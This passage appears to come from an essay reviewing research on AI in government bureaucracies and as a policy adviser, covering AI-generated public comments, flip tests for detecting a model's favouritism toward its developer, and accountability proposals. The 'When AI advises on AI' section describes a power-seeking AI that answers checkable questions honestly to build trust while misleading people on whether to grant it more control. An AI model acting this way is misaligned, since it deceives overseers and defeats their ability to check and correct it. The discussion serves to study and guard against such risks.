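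But another of Gilbert's examples suggests that a lack of information isn't always the problem. In 2014 Britain's justice ministry began paying private companies according to whether the offenders they supervised committed new crimes. Probation staff objected, and in 2016 a parliamentary committee warned that the payment model could not work, but the ministry went ahead anyway. Ending the contracts early cost a further £467 million.

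The legal scholar Nick Caputo defines bureaucracy as society's system for "perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale," and thinks AI could greatly improve it and make agencies easier for outsiders to examine. The economist James Broughel replies in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that incentives hold agencies back more than a lack of information does. An agency that has already decided what it wants could use AI to write a more impressive justification. Outsiders would then be examining the official reasoning, which may not be what led to the decision.

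Broughel also thinks AI could damage the information agencies receive. American agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules and respond to the significant ones. A detailed comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time, so it suggested that the sender knew the subject and had something at stake. With AI, a sender can produce one with almost no effort or expense. Even before AI could do this, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake, according to New York's attorney general.

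Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people who comment on a rule are well informed. An official who reads 500 comments at random will see about 50 of theirs. If AI raises the total to 100,000, the official has at most a 50% chance of seeing even one comment from those 100 people. An AI system could read all 100,000, but if every comment sounds expert, it would still need some other way to tell who is well informed. Informed people may also stop commenting.

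Caputo replies that Congress, courts and the public could also use AI to check an agency's decisions directly. This would change the agency's incentives, because officials would expect someone to find a weak argument. Caputo also agrees with Broughel that legal reform is probably necessary, so they disagree less than Broughel's title suggests. Broughel better explains what happens if agencies only buy the tools. The improvement Caputo hopes for depends on other institutions using the tools and having the power to act on what they find.

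*AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI models, markets and bureaucracies as different systems for processing complex information. On this view, adding AI to a ministry connects two imperfect systems, and how well they work together depends on both. Farrell's post *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* applies this to the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. People who believe officials exist to carry out a leader's program may see powerful AI as a convenient replacement for them, while people who value officials' expertise or independence would want something quite different from it. Farrell expects the actual effects to be messier than either view suggests.

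### When AI advises on AI

A ministry that asks an AI system how strictly to regulate AI companies has to worry about the system's stake in the answer, because one of those companies probably made it. This usually isn't a concern when the ministry asks about hospitals. The conflict is greater when a company asks its own model whether the next model is safe to release.

Forethought proposes detecting favoritism with "flip tests," which change only the name of the company in a question. If a model rates the seriousness of a safety incident 4 out of 10 when the report names its own developer, and 6 when the same report names a rival, the gap is evidence of bias. But a model that is equally lenient toward every company would rate both reports 4 and pass the test. Detecting that leniency requires a trustworthy judgment of how serious the incident was, which is what the model was consulted to provide.

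Asking a rival company's model would help against simple favoritism, but less against mistakes that the models share, such as underestimating AI progress.

Worse, the adviser could have aims of its own. Forethought warns that an AI system seeking power could mislead people on exactly the questions they can't check. Such a system might forecast a thousand elections and interest-rate decisions honestly. That record would normally be a reason to trust a forecaster, but it would be no evidence about the system's answers to the highest-stakes questions, such as whether it is safe to give it more control.

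Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, is more cautious about using AI to govern AI than about using it in bureaucracy generally. People may be unable to understand an AI system's decisions or tell whose interests it serves. The public may also reject rules it believes machines made, even good ones.

Officials might also use AI to avoid responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, use the term "ethics sinks" for arrangements in which responsibility is lost because nobody is sure whether to blame the AI or the people around it. They argue that this is avoidable because it results from how people design the technology and the institution. In line with this, Turobov and Coyle want a named official to approve each department's way of using AI, along with a written record of the instructions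 the AI follows.

Finnveden suggests a nonpartisan government agency that would use AI to inform decisions or check how other departments use it. Groups with opposing politics could also train their own truth-seeking models and see whether the answers agree. If a model trained by supporters of strict AI regulation and one trained by opponents both predicted that a law would fail, that would be much more convincing than a prediction from an AI company's model. The agreement would be less convincing if both groups had started from the same company's model, since their models could share its mistakes.

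The best tools may need huge amounts of computing power, which AI companies have but most public-interest groups can't afford. As a compromise, Forethought proposes that these poorer but more independent groups test the companies' tools and publish the results. This is cheaper than building rival tools, but it depends on the companies giving testers enough access.

### AI advice on the four tests

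The evidence on accuracy is good for short-term forecasting and promising for predicting the results of economic trials. There is much less evidence for scenario planning, reliability ratings and negotiation, where even the tools' proponents are still working out how to measure success. The experiment with two advisers suggests that AI can make ordinary people's forecasts more accurate, but a badly instructed adviser helped about as much as a good one.

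Forethought is mainly worried about decisions that are unprecedented, long-term or partly philosophical. Nobody can yet build up a track record on such questions, which is a serious problem for its plan. Better short-term forecasts could still help, for example by giving a regulator six months' warning of a dangerous capability.

Use is at an early stage. Policy Atlas had 50 users in the two departments Nesta describes, and they used it to research policy options rather than to forecast. A pilot of a few weeks also can't show whether a department will keep a tool after the person who championed it leaves.

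The pilots measured speed and satisfaction, so they provide no real evidence that anyone made better decisions. A department could gather such evidence by giving the tool to randomly chosen teams and asking outside experts to rate every team's advice without knowing which teams had used the tool. MYCIN's evaluators did something very similar in the 1970s. Experts in such a trial would still be rating advice rather than results, and the results of decisions about advanced AI may come too late to help anyone choose an adviser.
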